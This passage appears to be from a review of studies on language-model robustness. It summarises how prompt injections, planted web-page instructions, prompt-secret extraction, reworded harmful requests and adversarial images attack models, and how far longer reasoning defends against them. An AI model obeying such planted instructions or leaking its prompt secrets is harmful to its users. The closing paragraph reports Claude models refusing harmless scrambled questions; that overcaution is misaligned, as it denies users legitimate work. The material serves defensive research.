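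These error rates don't apply to everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it. They also kept a family of questions only if at least three of four people had solved the original. Even so, individual people got 90.8% of the remaining originals right, which is lower than the best models' score on a single try. Nobody measured how consistently people would answer all 16 times.

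### Reasoning as a defence

An attack on a language model usually changes text instead of brightness values. It might be a request worded to get around the model's rules, or a prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in a web page that the model reads for its user. Adversarial training is harder to apply to these attacks because nobody can specify every text an attacker might write, whereas a perturbation budget specifies every permitted change to a photo.

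In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for a defence that doesn't depend on knowing the attack. They studied o1-preview and o1-mini, two early models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They varied how much the models reasoned and did no adversarial training for these tasks. In one set of tests, the models solved arithmetic problems while an attacker controlled part of the prompt that the models were told to ignore. In another, the models answered questions using a web page with planted instructions. In many of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased.

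Forty people also attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five levels of reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. Attacks that had worked at one level succeeded 36% of the time when reused at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

More reasoning gave little protection where the rules were ambiguous, because an attacker could often reword a harmful request until answering it no longer clearly broke a rule.

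In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, allowing between 100 and 16,000 tokens of reasoning. The results were similar when judged by final answers alone. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest, and the share of the time it kept a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed.

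The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning itself, which users of some models can read. For R1-Qwen-14B, the share of prompt injections that left no trace in the reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20%. They explain this with a simple formula. If every token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something it shouldn't, then over $L$ tokens

$$\Pr[\text{leak}]\;\ge\;1-(1-p)^L$$

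With $p$ at one in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

How much the reversal matters depends on the attacker's goal. A password that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, even if the final answer leaves it out. But if a model considers a planted instruction and then rejects it, the attack has failed, and Wu and colleagues agree that this case is less worrying. Hiding the reasoning may not remove the risk if the model can act while it reasons. In a simulation where models could call outside programs mid-reasoning, the share of attacks that Phi-4-reasoning resisted fell from 100% to about 87% as the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

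Reasoning helped much less against altered images. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out that image attacks in the OpenAI study still fooled a version of o1 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning, down from 46%. They argue that a model can use extra reasoning only if it can still make sense of the attacked input, and that this ability depends on the model's training.

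The researchers tested this with three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. One had no adversarial training, one had a moderate amount and one had a lot. The attacker altered an image to make the model produce an insult, and in some tests they added an instruction to the model to ignore any text in the image. They measured resistance by the attacker's loss after 300 steps, where a higher loss means the model was further from producing the insult.

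| Adversarial training | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | attack succeeded |
| Moderate | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the model with extensive adversarial training. But this test added a warning rather than more reasoning, so InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model that takes images, provides more direct evidence. Extra reasoning barely improved its resistance to attack until McDonald and colleagues adversarially trained the part that processes images. After that, extra reasoning helped significantly.

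### Rewording and attack on the same models

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested both kinds of change on the same four models. Golsefid expanded 100 GSM8K problems into 4,473 altered versions of seven kinds, most of them graded from mild to severe. One kind rewords the problem, and another adds instructions that conflict with the task, ranging from a gentle suggestion to a false claim of authority. The altered scores in the table give more weight to versions whose text changed more.

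| Model | Original problems | Reworded | Conflicting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.5% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 91.7% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3% | 86.7% | 69.2% |
| Phi-4 mini | 72.3% | 68.5% | 56.1% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, mostly because of differences in general ability. All four kept 95 to 98% of their original accuracy after rewording. With conflicting instructions, o4-mini kept 89% and the other three kept about 78%, even though the original scores of those three ranged from 72% to 94%. So models that were better at the problems, or slightly better at coping with new wording, weren't reliably more resistant to conflicting instructions.

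Rewording never reduced any model's accuracy below 80% of its original level, but conflicting instructions did so for every model at some level of severity. Being a stronger model helped even less on problems with an impossible premise. The three stronger models pointed out the impossibility only 7 to 8% of the time, compared with 47% for Phi-4 mini.

The added instructions were the same for every model, so they are a weak stand-in for an attacker who adapts. If a model fails on one in 1,000 rewordings, an ordinary user will hardly notice, but an attacker who can try 1,000 independent rewordings has a 63% chance of finding a failure. Kelly, Golikov and their colleagues tested much stronger models than Golsefid did, but didn't attack them.

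Reasoning is the best candidate for improving robustness to both rewording and attack. It made Gemini 4 Carbon more consistent across variants of text questions and made o1-preview harder to attack, but in both studies it helped much less with images. Guarding against attack can, however, make a model worse at handling unusual text. Golikov and colleagues suspect that Claude 4.6 Opus refused their scrambled problems because its safety filters wrongly flagged them as attacks. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 still refused 1.6% of the time on the harmless questions of Humanity's First Exam, which lowered its strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%.
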